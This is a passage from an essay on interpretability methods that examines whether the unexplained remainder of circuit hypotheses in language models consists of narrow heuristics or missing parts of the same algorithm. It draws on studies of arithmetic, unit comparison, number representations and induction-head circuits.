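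If the test causes the gap, the gap should change with the type of ablation. The GPT-2 circuit above scored 87 percent in its original evaluation, but typically scored well over 100 percent when researchers removed connections between components instead of whole components. In other cases the method makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a model that has learned from examples to make every answer one too high. Removing certain attention heads returned it completely to ordinary addition, whether their outputs were replaced with zero, an average, or values chosen for each prompt.

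The score can change even when the test does no damage, because different ablations remove different information. Setting an output to zero removes everything in it, while replacing it with an average or with its value on another prompt preserves whatever is the same on all prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* gives the example of a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection is essential if the test uses zeros but dispensable if it uses values from another prompt. Both results are correct, because the first test measures whether the model needs the connection's output at all, while the second measures only whether it needs the part that varies between prompts.

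Researchers can reduce the damage by choosing a less disruptive replacement value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) sets a component to the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss. If the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12 under this method, a poor choice of constant probably caused some of the original gap. The remaining 0.12 could include damage too, since even the best constant may be unnatural for a given prompt.

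### How much of the gap do the heuristics close?

Suppose the researcher now adds a set of heuristic neurons to the circuit, and faithfulness rises from 0.80 to 0.93. This closes (0.93 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 65 percent of the gap. But adding almost any components brings the model closer to its intact state. If adding the same number of random components raises faithfulness only to 0.84, they close 20 percent of the gap. The heuristic neurons then close 45 percentage points more of the gap than random components do, and 35 percent of it remains.

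The random set of neurons should match the heuristic neurons in layer and in how active they are on sums, because any set of active neurons would look important compared with neurons that barely fire. A single random set may also be unrepresentative, so it is better to draw many. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, use 100 random circuits, built from connected paths between the model's input and output, and test whether a proposed circuit is more faithful than at least 90 percent of them.

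Even a fair comparison shows only that the added neurons matter more than average. The researcher should also add an equally large set of neurons that the algorithm predicts. If these also raise faithfulness to 0.93, the result gives no reason to prefer heuristics as the explanation.

The size of the unexplained part is also a poor guide to its importance, because even a small part could contain most of what makes a strong model strong. In the forum dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant points out that GPT-2 small is most of the way to GPT-4's performance on a scale that starts at an ablated model. The participant roughly estimated, but still wanted to check, that a loss of just over 2 percent on this scale would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5.

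### Why the order of adding parts matters

The parts' shares add up to the whole gap only if the parts contribute independently. The table shows two invented cases in which they don't. In the first, the heuristics and the missing pieces of the algorithm often support the same answers. In the second, neither helps much alone.

| | Overlapping parts | Parts that need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Original circuit | 0.80 | 0.80 |
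| With the heuristics | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| With the missing pieces of the algorithm | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| With both | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Heuristics' share of the gap if added first | 65% | 5% |
| Heuristics' share of the gap if added second | 25% | 45% |

In the left column, whichever part is added first gets the credit for the prompts that either could repair. Someone who adds the heuristics first might conclude that they are the main ingredient, while someone who first adds the algorithm's missing pieces would find that the heuristics matter half as much as those pieces. Averaging over both orders gives the heuristics 45 percent, but reporting both results is more informative because the average doesn't show the overlap.

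*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such relationships as logic gates. Any one of several inputs is enough at an OR gate, all are necessary at an AND gate, and each contributes separately at an ADDER gate. The order matters at OR and AND gates but not at ADDER gates. In the paper's experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connected different functions that the model needed together.

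OR gates are also why a faithful circuit can be incomplete. If a heuristic and a piece of the algorithm can each solve the same group of sums on their own, a search for a small circuit will tend to drop one of them. The unexplained part then makes the hypothesis look more complete than it is.

To detect these cases, Chen and colleagues combine two kinds of patching. One corrupts a component by copying in its activity from an altered prompt, and the other restores the component's normal activity in a run on the altered prompt. If two components back each other up, corrupting one does little harm, but restoring one brings the answer back. If both are necessary, corrupting one breaks the answer, and restoring only one does little to bring it back.

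Patching and ablation can disagree for a similar reason, as *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealized model. Suppose the right answer leads by 1 and two components each supply 0.5 of that lead. Removing either one leaves a lead of 0.5, so the answer doesn't change and the component looks dispensable. But patching in a value that supports a wrong answer by 0.6 lowers the lead by 1.1, to -0.1, which changes the answer and makes the same component look decisive.

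In real models, the performance losses from testing a hypothesis's claims separately don't add up to the loss from testing them together either. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, testing three claims about how a small model continues repeated text reduced recovered performance by 10, 21 and 49 percentage points separately, a total of 80, but by only 65 points together.

### From "incomplete" to "heuristics"

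The inference from an incomplete hypothesis to a bag of heuristics has roughly this form:

1. The hypothesis reproduces only 80 percent of the model's performance.
2. So the model does something that the hypothesis leaves out.
3. Language models contain many narrow heuristics.
4. So what the hypothesis leaves out consists mainly of heuristics.

The second step assumes that the test didn't cause the gap. The last step also requires that heuristics account for more of the *missing performance* than all the other candidates together. The third step doesn't establish this, because a model can contain thousands of heuristics that the hypothesis already covers or that contribute little to this task.

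The best argument for the missing premise is that researchers look for tidy mechanisms and describe those first, so the remainder should be less tidy than the model as a whole. This is plausible, but the usual thresholds select components by the size of their effect, so they also exclude weak parts of a tidy mechanism. The remainder could even contain a second general method that researchers haven't recognized.

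The participants in the dialogue disagree about this. One expects models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" and therefore doubts that explanations will ever recover 99 percent of performance, but also mentions interference and the side effects of ablation as obstacles. Another asks why the lost performance shouldn't mean that the explanation is wrong in some important way. The dialogue also suggests that the error may lie in the parts an explanation includes. For example, a neuron that researchers describe as detecting French text may respond to something more specific, and that difference may account for much of the neuron's usefulness to the model.

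The missing premise would be trivially true under the forum essay's loose definition of a heuristic, because even missing neurons for remainders after division by 20 would count.

### Why a long enough list fits any leftover

Even with a stricter definition, a researcher who goes looking for heuristics in the leftover will find some. Take 100 prompts and let g(i) be the difference between the model's score and the circuit's score on prompt i. Now choose 100 cues, such as "the first number ends in 5" or "the sum is above 90", and let c(i, j) be 1 if cue j applies to prompt i and 0 if it doesn't. A list of heuristics predicts the leftover as

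g(i) = s(1)·c(i, 1) + s(2)·c(i, 2) + … + s(100)·c(i, 100)

where s(j) is the strength of heuristic j. These are 100 equations with 100 unknown strengths. Provided that no cue is a weighted sum of the others, there is always a solution that fits every prompt exactly, even if the leftovers are random numbers. Looking for cues one at a time doesn't avoid the problem. Of 1,000 irrelevant cues, about 50 will pass a test that lets through 5 percent by chance.

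Very flexible hypotheses about algorithms have the same weakness. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites a result by Sutter and colleagues that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between the two is flexible enough. *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is* accepts that several lists of heuristics may explain the same forward pass, as long as each is faithful, complete, minimal and comprehensible. But two lists that fit the same prompts equally well may predict different behavior on new prompts, and then at most one describes what the model does there.

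*Held-out inputs* are the simplest safeguard against fitting chance patterns. The researcher chooses the heuristics and their strengths using one set of sums, then measures the rise in faithfulness on another. Holding out whole families of prompts helps, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends for circuits in general. For example, the first set might contain no sums whose first number is in the sixties. A real heuristic for numbers that end in 5 should still raise faithfulness on 65 + 35, while a list of heuristics fitted to chance patterns should not.

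Fixing the cues in advance prevents the researcher from redrawing a rule until it fits, for example by changing a range from 240–270 to 250–259. It also establishes how many cues are tested, so the researcher can set a stricter standard for each. When Shi and colleagues test many connections in a circuit, they divide the permitted rate of false alarms by the number of tests. Applied to 1,000 cues, the same method would reduce a rate of 5 percent to 0.005 percent for each cue.

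A rule can pass both checks without being the one the model uses, because cues often occur together. A first number that ends in 5 is also divisible by 5, and it makes a sum that ends in 5 or 0 more likely when round numbers are common. *Interventions that target one cue* address this problem. For example, 45 + 38 and 44 + 39 both equal 83, but only 45 + 38 starts with a number that ends in 5. If the suspected neuron matters, copying its activity from 45 + 38 into 44 + 39 should raise the logits of 80 and 85. Copying an unrelated neuron's activity should not.

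Such interventions can also succeed by activating pathways the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts and became active only when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. They then searched for directions in the running state through which an intervention could change the answer. On a pronoun task, when the pathways made single neurons behave unusually, 81 to 100 percent of the successful interventions found this way worked mainly through the planted pathways. A heuristic that such an intervention seems to confirm might therefore play no part in the model's normal answers.

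To catch these cases, Liu and Chen rerun the model with later neurons held within the ranges they show on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measure how much of the effect disappears. The check worked well when individual neurons left their usual ranges, but was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30 percent on a verb-agreement task, but only for interventions that Liu and Chen had kept away from the directions the model normally uses.

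## What was found when the unexplained part was examined?

Researchers often report how much of a model's behavior an account leaves unexplained without examining what the unexplained part contains. The most direct measurement of its contents comes from the June 2026 study by Sasaki and colleagues, in which language models answer questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The study starts from the exact rule for the task and examines what else predicts which answer a model prefers and how strongly it prefers it. It doesn't test a circuit hypothesis, because it assigns no functions to heads or neurons.

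### What the exact rule leaves over

The exact rule, explained earlier, takes the base-10 logarithms of the numbers and of their units, subtracts right from left for each pair, and adds the two differences. If this sum, the margin, is positive, the left quantity is larger. A margin of 1 means the left quantity is ten times as large as the right. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is −0.04, so the two are nearly equal.

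The team tested seven models on metric lengths, imperial lengths, metric masses and two mixtures of metric and imperial units. In every model, accuracy was high for large margins and fell as the margin approached zero. The errors of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, clustered where the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units nearly cancelled out. This fits the idea that coarse cues conflict in close comparisons, but a model that converted the units properly with some noise would also make most of its errors there.

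Sasaki and colleagues therefore tried to predict how strongly the model prefers one answer. They took the average log-probability per token of the left answer and subtracted that of the right answer. They then fitted weighted sums of various cues to this preference on 20,000 questions and tested them on 5,000 others, using

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average preference)

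An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse than that. For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, the exact margin alone reaches 0.690, which leaves 0.310. The *partial R²* is the share of this remainder that a set of cues explains:

partial R² = (R² of margin and cues together − R² of margin alone) / (1 − R² of margin alone)

The table gives the results. Its last column covers close comparisons, with margins between −0.2 and 0.2, where the larger quantity is at most 1.6 times the smaller.

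| Variables in the prediction | R², all questions | Share of the leftover explained | R², close comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 0.690 | – | 0.022 |
| Both quantities in a common unit | 0.692 | 1% | 0.035 |
| Number difference and unit difference, weighted separately | 0.712 | 7% | 0.063 |
| Which number is larger, which unit is larger | 0.817 | 44% | 0.763 |
| Thresholds on the two differences | 0.836 | 47% | 0.749 |
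| All coarse cues | 0.886 | 63% | 0.687 |

The large set of cues that explains the 63 percent includes the identity of each unit and many thresholds, such as whether the left number is above 100. Some thresholds apply to a quantity after conversion to a common unit, so not every cue is a surface feature of the question. The two simplest cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explain 44 percent.

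The exact margin adds almost nothing to the full set of cues. The cues alone reach 0.886, and adding the margin raises this to only about 0.887 (0.690 + 0.634 × 0.310). The fit is unlikely to be due to chance, because the test questions were new.

Weighting the number difference and the unit difference separately accounts for only 7 percent of the unexplained part, so the model isn't just giving one of them too much weight. The predictions improve when the preference can jump at the point where one number overtakes the other.

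### A missing control

These jumps make the comparison less fair than it looks, because the exact margin enters every prediction only as a linear term. A model that always compared quantities correctly and with equal confidence would have a preference of +1 when the left quantity is larger and −1 otherwise. If the margins were spread evenly between −5 and 5, the best straight line would reach an R² of only 0.75, even though the model follows the exact rule. For margins within 0.2 of zero, the same line would score about 0.06. The real test had extra questions with margins near zero, which would lower the overall score.

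The scores of 0.690 and 0.022 are therefore weak evidence against exact conversion. The missing control would add the sign of the margin, or thresholds on it, to the prediction. If these accounted for as much of the unexplained part as the coarse cues do, that part would mostly reflect the shape of the model's confidence.

The score of 0.763 for the two simplest cues in close comparisons is more informative. These cues always conflict when a close comparison involves two different metric units, because the units differ at least tenfold and the quantities by a factor of no more than 1.6. The cues are the same for "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "130 cm or 1.2 m", although the right answers differ. If the cues predict most of the model's preference in such cases, the model must often respond similarly to both questions, which a perfect comparer would not do.

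Each cue fails on its own in close comparisons. The larger number scores −0.195 and the larger unit −0.503, because each predicts a firm preference where the other favors the opposite choice. We would expect this if the cues partly cancel.

But some close comparisons may use only one unit, as in "110 cm or 120 cm", and for those pairs picking the larger number is the exact rule. The accuracy tests included such pairs. If the regressions did too, part of the 0.763 comes from questions on which the cue and the rule agree, so separate results for same-unit and different-unit pairs would be useful.

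The pattern is fairly robust across models. In the six models for which the paper compares these shares on metric lengths, the full set of cues explains 57 to 72 percent of the leftover, and the two simplest cues explain 35 to 54 percent. The pattern appears both in Qwen3 models, which split numbers mostly into single characters, and in Olmo 3 models, which split them mainly into groups of three digits. At least for this task, then, signs of coarse cues aren't limited to models that receive whole numbers as tokens.

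The two simplest cues do much worse on lengths that mix metric and imperial units, where they explain only 14 percent of the leftover for Qwen3-4B-Base and have an R² of −0.060 in close comparisons. A yard and a metre differ by less than a tenth, so knowing which unit is larger is little help in judging how much the difference matters. The cues do better when the question names the quantities first ("Between 110 cm and 1.2 m, which is larger?"), explaining 48 percent of the leftover on the same mixture of units.

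Finally, the unexplained part is variation in how strongly the model prefers an answer, and much of it may never change which answer the model gives. A model that prefers the right quantity slightly on one question and strongly on another is correct both times. So coarse cues don't necessarily cause 63 percent of the errors that the exact rule fails to predict.

### Changing the two differences inside the model

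Regression can show that a cue predicts the preference but not that the model uses it. The team therefore searched the running state for separate directions that encode the number difference and the unit difference, much as Feucht and colleagues did for months and offsets. They then ran the model on one question while copying in the number difference from a second question and the unit difference from a third.

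For example, "110 cm or 1.2 m" has a number difference of 1.96, and "5 m or 3 km" has a unit difference of −3. These add up to −1.04, so the model should choose the quantity on the right. If the unit difference comes from "4 mm or 9 cm" instead, it is −1 and the total is 0.96, so the model should choose the quantity on the left.

The test used 1,000 held-out examples, half of which should change the answer, so guessing would succeed 50 percent of the time. In Qwen3-4B-Base, copying at the last token of the second unit gave the predicted answer about 88 percent of the time at layer 8 and 92 to 96 percent at layer 20, depending on the search's random starting point. The researchers also searched for other variables, including the two quantities in a common unit and the four separate numbers and unit sizes. All of these worked better than chance but less well than the two differences. The ranking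 was the same in the other models tested and for all five sets of units.

The experiment is good evidence that the model represents and uses the two differences. It is weaker evidence for coarse cues, because the predicted answer comes from adding the exact differences. A model that compared the numbers, compared the units and added the results precisely would pass the test while following the exact rule. The experiment counts against the school method, which converts both quantities to one unit before comparing them.

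In a preliminary test, the team could also estimate the exact margin from the state at layer 18, more accurately than the plain difference between the two lengths. The information for a precise comparison may therefore be present to some degree, even if the model uses it poorly.

A sharper test would use interventions that change the sign of the exact sum but keep the coarse cues the same. With a unit difference of −2, the model should choose the right-hand quantity when given the number difference from "110 cm or 1.2 m", and the left-hand quantity when given the one from "130 cm or 1.2 m". If copying the differences still worked on such pairs, the model would be using more than coarse cues. The reported accuracy doesn't separate these cases from easy ones.

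The evidence favours the view that this unexplained part is mainly omitted heuristics, but the case depends heavily on the close comparisons. Sasaki and colleagues caution that a good summary of the model's behaviour doesn't identify its mechanism. Even the full set of cues leaves about 11 percent of the total variation unexplained, and nobody has examined what that consists of.

### The arithmetic neurons without a label

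Nobody has examined the unexplained parts of the arithmetic studies in this way. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the important neurons in Llama3-8B to at least one heuristic, which leaves about 290 of the 3,200 neurons for each operation. They inspected examples of these by hand and found no clear patterns. They suggest that such neurons might also belong to the bag of heuristics, if people could understand what they respond to. That may be true, but a neuron that matches no heuristic shouldn't count as evidence for the bag, and counting it makes the account hard to refute.

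Some of the unlabelled neurons may instead be parts of a Fourier method. The team's remainder rules stop at a divisor of 15, because no neurons matched the larger divisors they tried. But a neuron can follow a wave with a long period without responding to any single remainder. A wave of period 50 that peaks at multiples of 50 is high for results from 0 to 12, from 38 to 62, from 88 to 112 and so on. No single range, remainder or digit pattern describes this well. The researchers would probably have noticed a clean wave, which appears as evenly spaced stripes in their plots, but a mixture of two or three waves would be harder to recognize.

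Kantamneni and Tegmark, by contrast, suggest that Llama models may use additional or modified algorithms, because some of the Llama3-8B neurons in the heuristics study have firing patterns unlike those they saw in GPT-J. The evidence doesn't yet favour any of these readings, but fitting waves to the labelled and unlabelled neurons separately would help to decide between them.

The share of neurons that are unlabelled is also weak evidence of how important they are. To measure that, researchers would have to remove the 290 unlabelled neurons and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing equally active labelled neurons. If accuracy barely changed, the missing labels would hardly matter, but a large drop would mean that the five types of heuristic leave out something the model needs.

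The circuit as a whole has a separate unexplained part, which can't be due to omitted heuristic neurons because every circuit keeps all the feed-forward layers and their neurons. Faithfulness is 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction and 0.96 for division, but only 0.90 for multiplication, even though the multiplication circuit has 20 attention heads instead of six. The missing 0.10 for multiplication must come from the attention heads left out of the circuit, or from side effects of replacing their outputs with averages. Some neurons may work less well because they receive poorer input. Repeating the test with another kind of ablation could show how much of the gap is a side effect.

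### What the helix misses

Kantamneni and Tegmark asked whether the helix, their nine-value formula for how GPT-J represents a number, also works for tasks other than adding two numbers. They used the same patching test as for addition. The table shows how much each approximation of the number *a* raised the logit of the right answer, as a share of the rise produced by the model's real state, each at its best layer:

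| Task | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 83% | 39% |
| Is a odd or even? | 113% | 102% | 90% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5, for even a | 66% | 85% | 62% |
| x − a = 0, what is x? | 68% | 71% | 44% |

The principal components do better in the last three rows. Since they have the same number of dimensions as the helix, GPT-J's state must contain useful information about *a* that the formula does not capture. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude only that number representations may have additional structure.

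Some of that structure might be circles with periods 20 and 50, which would help with two of the tasks. When *a* is divided by 5 and rounded down, the last digit of the result repeats only every 50 numbers, so 3 gives 0 and 53 gives 10. When an even number is multiplied by 1.5, the last digit repeats every 20 numbers, so 2 gives 3, 12 gives 18 and 22 gives 33. The helix has circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, but none with period 20 or 50. The addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B include both of the missing periods. If GPT-J also stores numbers on circles with these periods, the helix formula leaves out what the two tasks need most, and the unexplained part would be the missing circles.

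This is a guess, but it would be easy to check. Two more circles would add four values to the formula, so a fair comparison would use 13 principal components. A set of narrow heuristics about *a* should be allowed the same number of values. If the larger helix matched the principal components on division and multiplication, heuristics would hardly be needed to explain the gap.

In the last task, by contrast, the answer is *a* itself, so the model mostly has to copy the number. The helix does only slightly worse than the principal components here, and even they reach just 71 percent. Copying may depend on details of each number's representation that no nine-value summary preserves.

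The account of addition is also incomplete. The 20 attention heads that Kantamneni and Tegmark analyzed provide 84 percent of the combined effect of all 448 heads. The other 428 provide the remaining 16 percent, an average of about 0.04 percentage points each. The first 17 heads provide 80 percent, so later heads add less. We would expect this pattern if the cut-off had excluded many weak parts of the method, but we can't tell what the excluded heads do from the size of their effects.

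The researchers' formula for single neurons preserved about three quarters of performance, and it fits the more important neurons better. The unexplained part may therefore lie disproportionately in neurons that each matter little.

One observation suggests that the unexplained part can contain components that work against the right answer. When the team replaced some of GPT-J's neurons with their averages, the logit of the right answer rose on average relative to the test's baseline, but accuracy didn't improve. The team suspects the change helped some prompts a lot and others not at all, but didn't investigate further. Either interference or heuristics that fire on the wrong sums could have this effect.

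### The 28 neurons and the large sums

When only the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified remain in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on addition falls from 95 to 86 percent, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers. They suspect that their cut-off for selecting neurons excluded ones with long periods.

The way the team chose the neurons makes this plausible. For each neuron, they divided the length of the part of its output vector that lies along the result's directions by the length of the whole vector, and kept the neurons that scored above 0.4. A neuron with a score of 0.35 also writes to the result, but it was left out with some 14,000 others. When the team copied totals from months questions into plain sums, they got answers that were exactly 100 too high. Those answers also suggest this, because a list of neurons without the longest periods would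 also lack the information that separates 14 from 114.

However, the errors on large sums could have a simpler explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that all three of their models, including Llama3.1-8B, did worse on larger numbers. If the right answer outscores the alternatives by a smaller margin on large sums, almost any damage to layer 18 will cause errors on those sums first. The missing control is to remove other sets of neurons whose removal reduces accuracy by the same amount and check whether the errors again fall on the large sums.

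Researchers could also examine the size of the errors. Without long periods, the model should often miss by a round amount such as 50 or 100, because the remaining waves hardly distinguish numbers that far apart. Random damage should produce more varied errors. Researchers could also restore the long-period neurons just below the cut-off and check whether this improves the model more than restoring an equal number of random neurons.

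The evidence still best supports the view that the unexplained part consists of missing pieces of the same method. The prediction about large numbers follows from that method, and nothing so far indicates that separate heuristics make up the unexplained part.

### Earlier hypotheses about text

An *induction head* is an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated passage. If the text contains "A B" and later another "A", the head looks up what followed the first "A" and makes "B" more likely. In 2022, Redwood Research tested this simple account in a small model and tried to refine it. The test used causal scrubbing, which replaces all activity that should be irrelevant under a hypothesis with activity from other texts. When its three claims were tested together, the account recovered only 35 percent of performance.

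Redwood's researchers revised the account so that the heads could use more of the surrounding text than single matching tokens, which recovered more of the model's performance. The additions mostly extend the original matching procedure, so the improvement is evidence that the first account left out parts of the same algorithm rather than unrelated heuristics. But a looser hypothesis also leaves more of the model's original activity in place, which tends to raise the recovered performance even if the new claim is wrong. A fair control would loosen the hypothesis by the same amount in a way unrelated to matching.

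Wang and colleagues' 2022 description of the GPT-2 circuit for sentences about John and Mary was incomplete in another way. In the earlier sentence about John buying flowers for Mary, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies "Mary". Part of the signal between these heads concerns the position of the repeated name, but the description didn't establish how the model represents that position.

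In 2024, Kissane and colleagues examined the circuit with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a layer's output down into learned features. They found that the positional signal depends partly on whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and". This cue would be of little use in sentences that introduce the two names differently. Among the text hypotheses, it is the clearest case of a heuristic that an account had missed. However, the cue belongs to heads that were already in the circuit, so the finding corrects the description of those heads and doesn't fill the gap left by omitted components. To connect the cue with the circuit's faithfulness, researchers would have to measure how well the circuit works when the cue is its only information about position.

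| Case | Leftover | Best-supported content |
|---|---|---|
| Metric lengths, Qwen3-4B-Base | 31% of the variation in preference | Coarse cues, though nobody has tested a non-linear version of the exact rule |
| Unlabelled neurons, Llama3-8B | 9% of the important neurons | Undetermined |
| Multiplication circuit, Llama3-8B | 0.10 of faithfulness | Omitted attention heads or side effects of ablation |
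| Number helix, GPT-J | Weaker than principal components on three of five other tasks | Additional number structure, possibly circles with periods 20 and 50 |
| Addition neurons in layer 18, Llama-3.1-8B | 9 points of accuracy | Long-period neurons of the same method |
| Induction heads, small model | 65% of performance under the simple account | Further pieces of the same matching procedure |
| John and Mary circuit, GPT-2 | The meaning of the positional signal | A narrow cue within heads already in the circuit |
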